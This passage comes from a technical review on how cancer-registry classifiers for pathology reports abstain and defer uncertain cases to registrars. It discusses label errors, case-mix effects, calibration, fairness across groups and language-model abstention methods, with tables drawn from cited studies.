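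The Kentucky model had passed 61 of the 62 reclassified reports. It was trained on labels that a registrar had assigned quickly and cautiously, and it reproduced that caution. If the sample is typical, about 32,000 reports in the test set are wrongly labeled "reportable". Correcting them would raise the Kentucky model's false-positive rate from 9.7% to about 19%, and the Seattle model's from 18.3% to about 27%. The Kentucky model's rate would still be lower, but nearly one in five irrelevant reports would reach staff.

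Some of the 62 may reflect a different standard rather than a mistake. The reviewers judged each report only by its own text, whereas the registry deliberately keeps reports that might help complete a case. For example, all six "History of Cancer" reports in the sample lost their reportable label.

Label errors also affect the count of missed cancers. The authors read 30 of the Kentucky model's 478 false negatives and found nothing reportable in 26 of them. The other four were real misses, all of them rare cases, including a benign brain condition and a cancer of the head and neck. The authors did not examine the Seattle model's misses in the same way. If the same share of those are wrongly labeled, the local model's advantage of 1,100 reports shrinks to about 140 real ones, plus any not yet found among the Seattle rejections.

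### Local training with fewer reports

Few registries have 1.4 million labeled reports. Fine-tuning requires fewer, because developers start with a network already trained on other text and continue its training on a smaller local set. Simkin, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Natural Language Processing Models Across Jurisdictions*, did this in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. They started with BCCRTron, a language model trained on about 1.1 million pathology reports in British Columbia, and fine-tuned it to separate cancer reports from others. They selected 31,694 training reports from a larger set that local staff had labeled, and needed only a desktop computer with one graphics card. British Columbia shared the model's weights, so no patient data moved between the provinces.

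The adapted model found 99% of cancer reports in a test set of 20,777, and 91% of the reports it flagged were cancers. GatorTron, the general medical model from which BCCRTron descends, did almost as well after the same local training, with 99% and 89%. GatorTron missed 48 cancer reports and BCCRTron missed 54. Earlier training on British Columbia's reports therefore seems to have added little once local labels were available, although the comparison is imperfect because the two models read different sections of each report. Flagging every report that either model flagged cut the misses to 24 but slightly increased false alarms. The researchers did not test a British Columbia filter before fine-tuning, so their results show that local training works but not how much accuracy the filter would have lost in the move without it.

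Local training still depends on local labels, which Kentucky's experience shows can be very unreliable. Many registries also have no record of which report supported a tumor's codes. In *Learning from Lost Provenance*, Ruocco, Simkin and colleagues (2026) trained a network on all of a patient's reports together to predict the type of cancer, then used the weight it gave each report as a measure of relevance. They kept the top quarter of reports and trained an ordinary classifier on those. On 2025 reports that registrars had labeled one by one, the classifier's average F1 score across cancer types (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.83, compared with 0.68 when every report about a patient received the same label. Sarcoma was the main exception. Its score fell from 0.68 to 0.38, so a registry that cleans its training data this way needs to check the rarer cancers separately.

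## Why rejections rise at a new registry, and why they sometimes do not

Abstention does not always rise when a model moves to a new registry. On histology, it rose in Utah, New Jersey and New Mexico. Compared with the validation reports, California's abstention rate hardly changed on histology and fell on subsite. On behavior, abstention stayed at zero in Utah and New Jersey while errors increased.

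Differences in case mix and wording between registries can raise or lower the abstention rate. A different coding rule adds errors without changing the abstention rate.

### Separating case mix from everything else

Suppose that reports fall into classes, such as cancer types. Class *c* makes up a share p_c of reports at the training registries and q_c at the new registry. The model abstains on a share a_c of that class at the training registries and a′_c at the new one. The overall abstention rates are Σ p_c a_c and Σ q_c a′_c, and the difference between them is

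change = Σ (q_c − p_c) a_c + Σ q_c (a′_c − a_c)

The first sum, the case-mix part, is the change that would occur if the model rejected each class at the same rate as before. The second sum, the within-class part, covers everything else, including changes in wording. Demographers use the same arithmetic to compare death rates in populations with different age distributions.

For Hanson's metastasis model, the case-mix part of the increase is 3.9 points. New Jersey has a larger share of metastatic reports than Seattle (31% compared with 18%), which would raise the model's overall abstention rate from 23.4% to 27.3% at the abstention rates given earlier.

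### What a network tuned to 97% accuracy declines

The best data for a larger example come from the 2025 study in which Dhaubhadel and colleagues tuned a DAC to high accuracy on every task. They used 1,036,784 reports from Louisiana and Kentucky and set no limit on abstention. In the last row, a report counts as answered only if the network answered all five tasks.

| Task | Baseline accuracy | Abstention rate | Retained accuracy |
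|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 91.8% | 17.54% | 97.60% |
| Histology | 78.6% | 78.54% | 97.45% |
| Subsite | 68.7% | 72.03% | 97.48% |
| Laterality | 91.7% | 21.46% | 97.59% |
| Behavior | 98.0% | 0.29% | 97.87% |
| All five | 52.2% | 87.32% | 97.46% |

The histology result is poor even for a network that is right only 78.6% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot compare classifiers with an ideal one that answers every report it would get right before any it would get wrong. At this baseline accuracy, the ideal classifier could answer about 81% of reports and still be 97.45% accurate, whereas the DAC answered 21%. Better ranking could not raise the DAC's share all the way to 81%, because some labels depend on documents the network never receives.

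The next table covers lung and breast cancer histologies. The last column is calculated from rounded rates. The calculation assumes the published sensitivity is a share of all reports in a class, because sensitivity and abstention add up to about 100% for the common types.

| Histology | Reports | Baseline accuracy | Abstention rate | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung: adenocarcinoma | 54,821 | 93.5% | 87.8% | 99% |
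| Lung: squamous cell carcinoma | 32,012 | 85.0% | 77.1% | 99% |
| Lung: small cell carcinoma | 17,255 | 89.2% | 58.7% | 100% |
| Lung: non-small cell carcinoma | 8,695 | 39.8% | 99.2% | 0% |
| Lung: all others | 24,655 | 38.3% | 96.2% | 66% |
| Breast: ductal carcinoma | 193,345 | 95.3% | 60.2% | 100% |
| Breast: lobular carcinoma | 20,596 | 79.7% | 85.7% | 96% |
| Breast: mixed ductal and lobular | 9,258 | 38.6% | 94.1% | 0% |
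| Breast: ductal mixed with other types | 15,323 | 40.0% | 98.0% | 0% |
| Breast: all others | 26,425 | 34.0% | 97.6% | 4% |

Weighted by the number of reports, the abstention rate is 69.3% for breast cancer and 83.9% for lung cancer. The overall rate is 78.54%, so the rate for all other cancers together must be about 81.2%. A registry with more lung cancer and less breast cancer would therefore have a higher abstention rate even if its reports used the same wording.

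The effect is smaller than these rates might suggest. Breast cancer makes up about 26% of the reports, lung cancer 13% and other cancers 61%. In the invented example below, the new registry's share of breast cancer is ten percentage points lower and its share of lung cancer ten points higher, and the network also abstains somewhat more often in every group.

| Cancer | Share, training registries | Share, new registry | Abstention rate, training registries | Abstention rate, new registry | Case-mix part | Within-class part |
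|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 26% | 16% | 69.3% | 73.0% | −6.9 | +0.6 |
| Lung | 13% | 23% | 83.9% | 88.0% | +8.4 | +0.9 |
| Other | 61% | 61% | 81.2% | 84.0% | 0.0 | +1.7 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 78.5% | 83.2% | +1.5 | +3.2 |

This large change in case mix adds only 1.5 percentage points to the abstention rate. A similar DAC's abstention rate for histology was 6.9 points higher in New Mexico than in validation. At the rates above, about 47% of all reports would have to shift from breast to lung cancer to produce that increase, which is more than the share that were breast cancer. Something else must have changed in New Mexico, either the mix of cancers within these broad groups or how the network handles similar reports.

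The choice of classes matters because a shift in the mix of cases within a class can change that class's abstention rate. If small cell carcinoma became rarer among lung cancers and unusual types became more common, the abstention rate for lung cancer would rise even if the rate for each histology stayed the same. An analyst who grouped cases only by broad cancer site might wrongly attribute the rise to the laboratories' wording.

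Fine-grained differences in case mix can also lower accuracy. Suppose the share of breast reports coded as mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma doubles from 3.5% to 7%, replacing reports of ductal carcinoma, while the network's abstention and error rates for each histology stay the same. Its abstention rate on breast reports would rise from 69.3% to 70.5%. The share of its answers that are wrong would also rise, from about 1.9% to 2.7%, because the network answers 5.9% of the mixed reports and gets essentially all of those wrong. Case mix alone can therefore produce the pattern in Utah and New Jersey, where the network both abstained more and made more errors.

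### Four reasons for errors and abstentions

To learn why histology is so difficult, Dhaubhadel and colleagues used GradInp, which multiplies a word's input values by how strongly the network's output responds to them. This gives each word a positive or negative weight for a given code. They added up the weights of the important words in about 13,000 reports and used principal component analysis to plot the reports in two dimensions. Reports with similar evidence appeared close together, and they found four sources of error.

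First, some codes are subtypes of others. Adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma are both types of non-small cell carcinoma, but the network treats the three codes as unrelated. In one report, the preliminary diagnosis made during the biopsy was non-small cell carcinoma, and the final diagnosis was squamous carcinoma. Both diagnoses are true, but only one is the correct code.

Registry labels can also disagree with the report text. One report in the study described invasive ductal carcinoma, and the network coded it that way, but the registry coded it as mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma. The registrar may have found the lobular part in another document.

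Other reports contain conflicting evidence, such as the words "squamous" and "adenocarcinoma" together, or too little information to identify any histology. When a breast cancer report named no histology, the network sometimes answered ductal carcinoma anyway and was right, because that is by far the most common type.

How often a classifier's answer is right depends on case mix as well as on the text. Suppose that, at the training registries, 95% of reports with a certain vague description are ductal carcinoma, so the odds are 19 to 1. If the other types are twice as common relative to ductal carcinoma at a new registry, and each type is described as before, the odds fall to 9.5 to 1 and an answer of ductal carcinoma is right only 90.5% of the time. The network still gives ductal carcinoma a probability of 95%, because the text is the same, so it abstains on these reports no more often than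 before.

The study does not show how common each source of error is, because the researchers included at most 1,000 reports for each combination of correct and predicted code to keep common types from dominating the plots. They studied only Louisiana and Kentucky, and the proportions could easily differ elsewhere, for instance if a laboratory prints preliminary diagnoses in its final reports or sends the registry many lymph node biopsies.

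### Seven registries, each left out in turn

De Angeli and colleagues used 2,059,758 reports from seven states to test how much accuracy varies between registries. They trained networks on six registries, then tested them on held-out reports from those six and on all the reports from the seventh. They repeated this, leaving out each registry in turn.

The study used two kinds of F1 score. *Micro F1* is the same as accuracy here, so common cancers dominate it. *Macro F1* averages the separate scores for each code, so a code with ten reports counts as much as one with 100,000. The table gives the average drop at the new registry, in points, for five of the seven training methods.

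| Training method | Histology, micro | Histology, macro | Subsite, micro | Subsite, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.57 | 5.36 | 4.16 | 7.35 |
| Extra weight on rare codes | 1.81 | 4.28 | 3.76 | 8.61 |
| Two-phase training | 3.48 | 11.92 | 5.59 | 12.44 |
| Two-phase training with extra weight | 3.12 | 13.98 | 5.48 | 15.83 |
| Average of 12 networks | 2.43 | 6.17 | 4.75 | 9.06 |

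The paper's discussion cites drops of up to 3.48 and 13.98 points for histology, and 5.59 and 15.83 points for subsite, as evidence against the ordinary network. Those drops came from the two-phase methods, which train first without the 50 most common codes and then on all codes. The ordinary network lost much less, though it also lost more on the macro score.

Tests at the training registries can also overstate how much a method will help at new ones. Two-phase training with extra weight on rare codes raised the macro score for histology from 40.9 to 51.7 at the training registries, but only from 35.5 to 37.7 at the new registries. The network may have memorized details of the few available reports on each rare cancer.

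De Angeli and colleagues attribute part of the losses to case mix. When they compared one left-out registry with the other six, common histologies made up similar shares of cases, but the shares of rare ones differed considerably. Some codes that were rare in the training data were much more common at the new registry, and the network had few examples to learn them from.

This can't explain everything, because accuracy fell on common codes too. The two most common histologies make up 41% of reports. On the remaining reports, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 69.9% to 66.6% at registries it was not trained on. If the two common codes have a similar share everywhere, its accuracy on them must have fallen from about 95% to 93%. Scarce training data is unlikely to have caused that drop, because the network had hundreds of thousands of examples of these codes. The researchers suspect that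 registries also differ in vocabulary, but did not test this.

None of these networks could abstain, so the study shows how many additional errors they made but not how many of those errors a confidence score would have flagged.

### How unfamiliar wording affects confidence

A network computes a score *z* for each code and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the network gives three codes scores of 6, 2 and 1. Their probabilities are 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%, so the network answers at most thresholds. Suppose also that 4 points of the leading score come from the phrase "infiltrating duct carcinoma". Another laboratory calls the same tumor "invasive carcinoma of no special type", a phrase that was rare in the network's training data. Without the familiar phrase, the scores are 2, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 42%, 42% and 16%. The network then abstains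 at any threshold above 42%, and a registrar codes the report.

Layout can also raise rejections. The network in the seven-registry study processed only 1,500 words of each report, so a laboratory that adds long standard passages to its reports could push the diagnosis past that limit.

But a network can also be confident about unfamiliar text. If a laboratory prints each patient's earlier diagnoses in a new place, the network may find "infiltrating duct carcinoma" in a report on a new lobular tumor. The convolutional network in that study keeps only the strongest match for each phrase, wherever it occurs, and examines at most five words at a time, so it could learn that "history of" changes the meaning of the next few words, but not that a heading several lines earlier does. If the description of the new tumor is also unfamiliar, there is little evidence against the old diagnosis, and the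 wrong code can get a probability of 97.6%.

Abstention therefore rises when new wording removes familiar evidence, but may not rise when the new wording supplies misleading evidence. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), an early large comparison, found both kinds of result. It tested several ways of estimating uncertainty on altered images, text and advertising data. As the data became less familiar, accuracy fell and the uncertainty estimates got worse for every method.

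In the text experiment, a network learned to sort messages from ten internet newsgroups. It was 95.5% accurate on new messages from the same groups. It was then tested on messages from ten other newsgroups, for which every available answer was wrong, and on sentences from an unrelated collection. Most methods were least certain about the unrelated sentences. On the messages from other newsgroups, only ensembles of ten networks were consistently less certain than on familiar ones. Rescaling the probabilities on familiar data, a common way to correct overconfidence, did little to lower the network's confidence.

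More recent experiments measure the effect on abstention directly. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the names of people, organizations and places in company filings, then tested them on financial news and on tweets about general topics. They fixed all thresholds using the filings. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. For one of the models, AUROC fell from 0.922 on filings to 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets.

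The researchers also tested a small language model. When it answered only the 40% of sentences from filings that it was most confident about, the share of sentences with an error fell from 34.3% to less than 2%. On news, abstention reduced the share from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%, but only when the model answered few sentences. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no confidence score could identify a useful number of correct ones.

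Moving between cancer registries is a much smaller change than moving from filings to tweets. The DAC in Utah and New Jersey was still 98% accurate on the sites it coded, so its ranking of reports remained useful. But a model's confidence scores can become a less reliable guide to its errors without becoming useless. Rabanser and Papernot found this with tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The trade-off between accuracy and coverage moved further from the ideal, so abstention separated easy images from hard ones less effectively.

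In extreme cases, abstention can lower accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a test of satellite image models in which researchers added effects such as clouds and motion blur to the images. Rejecting the 10% of images the models were least confident about improved accuracy on clean data. The benefit fell to zero as the images got worse, and the most overconfident models became less accurate on the images they kept.

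### A fall in accuracy without overconfidence

A model is perfectly calibrated if its answers with a score of *t* are right with probability *t*, for every *t*. For example, 95% of its answers with a score of 0.95 are right. Such a model is never overconfident, but its retained accuracy can still fall if more of its answers score just above the threshold, as noted for the R4 test.

For a calibrated model, retained accuracy is the average score of the answered reports. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 reports at its training registries. Half of these answers have a score of 0.99 and half have 0.95, so retained accuracy is

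0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 97%

At a new registry, the model again answers 700 of 1,000 reports, but only 20% of the answers have a score of 0.99 and 80% have 0.95. Retained accuracy is now

0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 95.8%

The abstention rate is 30% at both registries, and each score still corresponds to the same probability of error, but the expected number of wrong codes rises from 21 to about 29.

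Slightly harder reports may lower many confidence scores from 0.99 to 0.95 without pushing any below the threshold for abstaining. Raising the threshold above 0.95 would increase accuracy to 99% on the reports the model classifies, but it would classify only 140 reports instead of 700.

In this example, the registry could detect the problem without knowing the correct codes, because the average score of the answered reports falls from 0.97 to 0.958. This works only if the scores stay calibrated, and Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on familiar data usually does not carry over to unfamiliar data.

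### The same words with a different code

In *Toward structuring real-world data*, Preston, Wei and colleagues (2023) examined a case where the registrars' practices seem to have mattered more than the patients' documents. They used records on 135,107 cancer patients from health systems in five western US states. They trained their model on patients in Oregon and tested it in Oregon, in Washington and in the other three states. The model's input for each patient was pathology reports, radiology reports and notes on operations.

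The main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of assigned codes that are correct, and recall is the share of correct codes that the model finds. A model with both high precision and high recall has an AUPRC close to 100.

| Item | Oregon, test patients | Oregon, second test group | Washington | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor site | 76.7 | 76.4 | 73.5 | 73.0 |
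| Histology | 87.2 | 87.6 | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Tumor size and extent before surgery | 79.3 | 78.8 | 73.5 | 73.5 |

The second group of Oregon patients had almost the same results as the first, so the drop elsewhere is unlikely to be chance. Preston and colleagues examined the histology errors and attributed much of the drop to differences in how detailed the registrars' codes were. Some registrars used 8046, non-small cell carcinoma, where others used 8140, adenocarcinoma, the most common type of non-small cell carcinoma. The researchers do not say how many errors this explains. They attribute the drop in the third row to case mix, because the other states had more borderline cases.

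Under the SEER instructions quoted by Dhaubhadel and colleagues, if a report describes a non-small cell carcinoma "consistent with" adenocarcinoma, the registrar uses the specific code when a physician has confirmed the diagnosis or the patient receives treatment for it. Otherwise, the registrar uses 8046. The information needed to choose the code may therefore be in a clinic note that one registry receives and another doesn't.

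A model that reads only the report can't detect this difference. If two registries send it the same text, it gives both the same answer with the same confidence, even if their registrars would code the text differently.

Suppose such descriptions account for 200 of 10,000 answered reports. Registrars at the training registries almost always use 8140, so the model does too and is right on 98% of the 200. Registrars at a new registry use 8046 more often, so the model is right on only 60%. The 76 additional errors lower its retained accuracy from 97% to 96.2% without changing its abstention rate.

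Inconsistent coding at the training registries may offer some protection against errors at a new one. If registrars there had split these reports evenly between the two codes, a DAC would probably have learned to abstain on them. The DAC in Louisiana and Kentucky abstained on 99.2% of reports coded as non-small cell carcinoma. A model trained where registrars code consistently has no such disagreement to learn from, and may be more likely to misclassify reports from a registry with a different practice.

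Research on abstention has mostly not addressed registries that apply a new rule to familiar text. Liang and colleagues distinguish errors on familiar inputs, errors on inputs whose correct answer is not among the model's options, and errors on inputs that look different but have a familiar answer. A new code corresponds to the second kind and new wording to the third, but a new rule for familiar text fits neither.

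### Unequal effects on different groups

Retained accuracy is an average, and abstention can raise it while making some groups worse off. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five image and text datasets in which models tend to rely on misleading clues. In one, models had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment.

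In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group. It raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. In a test on hair color in celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence score, made negative if the answer is wrong. At a threshold *t*, the model abstains when the margin is between −*t* and *t*. Abstention helps a group if it removes a larger share of the group's wrong answers than of its right ones. The table gives an invented example in which each group's margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 1.

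| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Coverage | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Abstention helps the first group most and harms the third. Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric distributions with a certain regular shape, including the normal, abstention raises accuracy on the remaining cases if accuracy without abstention is above 50%. Below 50%, abstention lowers it, because the model's most confident answers are the most likely to be wrong.

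Histologies provide an example from cancer registries, although a DAC does not use a simple threshold. Five of the ten lung and breast groups in the 2025 study had a baseline accuracy below 50%, and in four of them accuracy was even lower on the reports the DAC answered. The exception was the group of other lung cancers, perhaps because it includes some types with distinctive names. Accuracy rose from 95.3% to almost 100% for ductal carcinoma but fell from 38.6% to about zero for mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma. The network never assigned the mixed code, so it miscoded every such report it answered.

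Accuracy can also differ between patient groups. In Oregon, Preston and colleagues found that their model identified the tumor site correctly for 69.6% of white patients but only 48.3% of Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients. They did not test abstention, but a gap this large is a reason to check whether abstention would widen it.

*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) extends the result to models that predict a number instead of a category. When a model of annual medical expenses declined to predict its least certain cases, its predictions improved for women, the majority in that data set, and got worse for men. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that sending uncertain cases to people is not neutral, because uncertainty is often concentrated in underrepresented groups.

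A classifier can be equally accurate across subgroups and still abstain more often on some of them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold rejects cases from the smallest subgroups most often because the model has the least evidence about them. The paper proposes using evidence from broader groups to make predictions for small ones, and abstaining only where the evidence rules out every consistent answer. For a registry, frequent abstention on a rare cancer takes up staff time but may protect accuracy, so equal abstention rates are not necessarily a good goal.

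Abstention rates do not always differ much between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports a test of models that predict whether students will answer questions correctly. With a target abstention rate of 20%, the actual rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category. However, it rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones, which the researchers attribute to differences in difficulty.

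Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to perform well on the group they classified least accurately. These models had similar accuracy across groups before abstaining, and abstention then improved accuracy for every group. The method requires group labels during training. Registries have these labels for cancer types but may lack them for other characteristics.

Another approach is to include fairness in the abstention rule. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) uses abstention to satisfy fairness requirements without giving up accuracy, though the classifier then answers fewer cases. A simpler version sets a separate threshold for each group. A registry could do this by laboratory, because it knows which one sent each report, but not by histology, which it does not know until someone has coded the report.

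## Large language models and newer deferral systems

The tests described so far used networks trained on registry reports. Since 2025, researchers have also tested large language models on this kind of work. These models learn from huge collections of general text and follow a written prompt, so a registry can use one without labeled reports of its own.

No published study appears to have set a language model's abstention rule at one registry or hospital and then tested the model with the same rule at another. Existing studies address narrower questions, such as how well a model's confidence scores identify its errors and whether the model abstains when a text lacks the necessary information.

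### Four ways to make a language model abstain

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a model must code the site of a tumor from a report that mentions both the lung and the colon. Researchers could make it abstain in four ways:

- Token probability: the prompt lists the sites as lettered options, and the model gives the letter for lung a probability of 60%. That number is the confidence score, much like the highest probability of a conventional classifier.
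- Stated confidence: the prompt asks the model how sure it is, and the model writes "90%". This number need not match the token probability.
- Agreement: the researchers run the prompt five times with some randomness, or reword it five times. If four of the answers are lung, the score is 80%.
- An explicit option: the prompt adds "cannot tell" to the list of sites, and the model abstains by choosing it.

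The first three methods need a threshold. When the model is given an explicit option to abstain, how often it does so depends largely on the wording of the prompt. A frozen rule for a language model therefore has to include the prompt as well as the model and any threshold.

Some systems combine these methods. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, researchers sampled five answers from GPT-4o and weighted each one's vote by the model's stated confidence. *Show Your Work*, on eligibility criteria for clinical trials, describes a model that can answer "UNCLEAR" and must quote text to support any other answer. A second model checks whether the quotation supports the answer, and the system discards answers that fail this check.

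### How well the scores pick out errors

*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, first posted in 2025 and since revised) compares several scores on the task of sorting published case reports into seven diagnoses. The table gives averages over the six open models tested. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Source of the confidence score | Errors with no abstention | Errors among answers at 20% abstention | AUROC |
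|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 53.6% | 47.9% | 0.760 |
| Stated confidence | 46.4% | 40.1% | 0.695 |
| Agreement across eight prompts | 48.0% | 42.5% | 0.694 |
| Agreement across repeated answers | 23.3% | 21.1% | 0.584 |
| Simulated descriptions | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.923 |

Agreement across repeated answers gave the most accurate classifications of the four common methods but the least useful confidence score. Abstaining on a fifth of the cases barely lowered its error rate, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are, may have contributed. The researchers used 0.2 for their main results, and repeated answers vary little at that level. The deprescribing study used 0.8.

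The risk-coverage curves show the same weakness. On a set of symptom descriptions, AlpaCare-7B's error rate with repeated-answer agreement fluctuated between 14% and 49% over the first half of the coverage range instead of rising steadily. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 40% with repeated-answer agreement, 59% with token probabilities and 13% with simulated descriptions.

The researchers' own method uses simulated descriptions. The language model writes invented patient descriptions for each candidate diagnosis, and software converts these and the real description into lists of numbers called embeddings. The software raises the probability of diagnoses whose invented descriptions lie close to the real one, then repeats the process with a stricter distance limit.

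The gain over the common methods is large, but it may come mostly from the embeddings. The researchers also built a simple classifier that compares embeddings directly, and calibrated it using labels for a fifth of the cases. In a test with one language model, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.950, compared with 0.922 for the simulations. A registry with some labeled reports might do as well with the simpler method. Simulation would also take a lot of computation for histology, which has more than 500 possible codes instead of seven.

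### When the text lacks the answer

An explicit abstention option works only if the model chooses it when it should. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Abstain*, using multiple-choice questions from two medical question collections. They added an abstention option to each question, then made a second version by having another language model remove the fact most needed to answer it.

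The table shows results for four open models on one collection, MedQA, without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. Retained accuracy is calculated from the published rates, which count an abstention as a wrong answer.

| Model | Abstention rate, full question | Abstention rate, key fact removed | Retained accuracy, full question | Retained accuracy, key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
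| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 3.6% | 70.6% | 55.0% |
| Phi-4 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.1% | 21.4% | 63.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.2% | 48.9% | 61.6% | 48.9% |

Removing the key fact lowered retained accuracy by 12 to 16 points for all four models. Abstention rates barely rose for Llama and Phi-4, so anyone who monitored only those rates would have missed the drop in accuracy. The Qwen models abstained noticeably more, but not enough to prevent the drop.

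In a sample of 49 shortened questions, reviewers judged that a clinician should abstain on 38. The Qwen models they checked abstained on five of those 38 (13% recall) and on two of the other 11.

The prompt may explain part of this reluctance. In it, the researchers told the models that one option was correct and asked them to make their "best effort" to select it. Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. Adding four worked examples lowered the abstention rate of Qwen2.5 7B on full questions from 38.2% to 12.5%.

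The published abstention rate is zero for every GPT model in every condition. This may be a recording error, because GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy on MedQA fell by 13 points when the researchers added an option to abstain, even though the model is recorded as never choosing it.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* reports no significant correlation between abstention rate and accuracy on a test that included an "I don't know" option.

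### Tests on cancer pathology reports

The metastasis model that Hanson described comes from *Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports* (2025), in which Krawczuk, Fox and colleagues trained a HiSAN on 60,471 reports from the Utah, New Jersey, Seattle and Louisiana registries. The HiSAN's recall was 0.894, compared with 0.824 for Llama 3, a general language model given only a prompt. When the HiSAN abstained on its least certain reports, its recall on the remaining 72.9% rose to 0.969.

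That last figure excludes the reports the HiSAN declined to classify. These included 48% of the metastatic reports, so the model could identify at most 52% of metastatic reports without help from staff. Its abstention rate also varied by cancer type and was 57.8% for cancers of the ovary and fallopian tube, about twice the overall rate.

The researchers trained and tested the model on reports from the same registries. They divided the reports into five parts, keeping all of a patient's reports in the same part, then trained on four parts and tested on the fifth. The results therefore do not show how often the model would abstain in a state outside the study.

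They also don't show how well Llama 3 would abstain. The prompt let it answer "undetermined", but the researchers scored that as one of three labels. They did not add a confidence score, in part because sampling repeated answers would have taken too much computing time.

For full ICD-O-3 coding, language models had much lower accuracy. *Automated Tumor International Classification of Diseases Coding of Real-World Pathology Reports* (2026) describes a test of five open models on 21,364 reports from a large German hospital. The best F1 scores were 71.6% for the exact site code and 34.7% for the exact morphology code, which records the histology. The abstract gives no abstention rate and no accuracy at a confidence threshold.

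The morphology score puts a rough limit on how many reports the model could answer. If each report has one correct code and the model proposes one, F1 equals accuracy. To keep 97% accuracy on the reports it answered, the model could then answer at most 36% of all reports, even if its confidence score ranked every right answer above every wrong one. A real confidence score would rank them less well, so the model would answer fewer.

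The most detailed results on abstention come from a single center in India. Mallick and Roy (2026), in *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, tested two decision models, a type of language model introduced in September 2026. A decision model chooses from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. It returns a probability for each option, which makes it easy to set a threshold for abstaining.

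The researchers had the models extract 25 items from each of 1,113 reports on mouth cancers. The smaller model, Tev1, was right on 91.7% of items when it had to answer them all. With a threshold of 0.90, it answered 69.7% of items at an accuracy of 97.7%, and with a threshold of 0.95, it answered 60.0% at 98.9%. Accuracy at either threshold would meet the registries' usual 97% target, but many of the items were far easier than histology. For example, one item was the number of separate tumors, which was one in 97.8% of reports.

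Tev1 also missed every case in one category, which the average did not show. In 532 reports the surgeon had removed no bone, but Tev1 never chose "Bone not resected" and labeled the bone "Not involved" instead. Its answers on bone were right in only 50.3% of reports, although it gave them an average probability of 84.5%. Its probabilities were well calibrated over all 25 items, so a check of overall calibration would not have found this error.

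Mallick and Roy also simulated a newer kind of deferral, in which uncertain answers go to a stronger model before any go to a person. When Tev1 sent the stronger model every answer with a probability below 0.94, which was 38% of answers, overall accuracy rose to 98.2%. The stronger model alone was 98.6% accurate, so deferral saved computation but was no more accurate than using the stronger model for everything.

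The other decision model, Nimble, was right on only 48.8% of tumor stages (the T category), compared with 99.2% for Tev1. It labeled 194 of 332 T2 tumors as T0, which means no tumor. The researchers traced the problem to sending all 25 questions in one request. Accuracy improved when they sent two at a time, using the same model and reports. A registry that copied the model and threshold but changed the number of questions per request could therefore get very different results.

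### The closest substitutes for a test at a new registry

Some studies freeze a threshold but test it on data from the same source. *RadAnnotate* (2026) used 256 sentences to set thresholds for labeling radiology reports, then tested them on another 255 from the same collection. For one type of finding, no threshold reached any of the accuracy targets, so the researchers sent every report with that type to a person. This is a sensible way to set a rule, but it can't show how well the rule would work at another hospital.

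Other studies evaluate models across institutions but do not test a confidence threshold. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* reports that an off-the-shelf language model accurately identified nursing home residents among patients admitted to 13 hospitals. This result is encouraging for accuracy on a simple question, but it provides little evidence about whether a confidence score would mean the same thing at different hospitals.

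The closest match, *Just how sure are you?* (2026), describes models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images, rather than clinical text, and state their confidence. The researchers applied the same confidence threshold to familiar and unfamiliar image collections. Models not specifically trained to state their confidence answered nearly as often on hard collections as on easy ones. The model that the researchers trained to do so abstained when its confidence was low and made fewer wrong recommendations.

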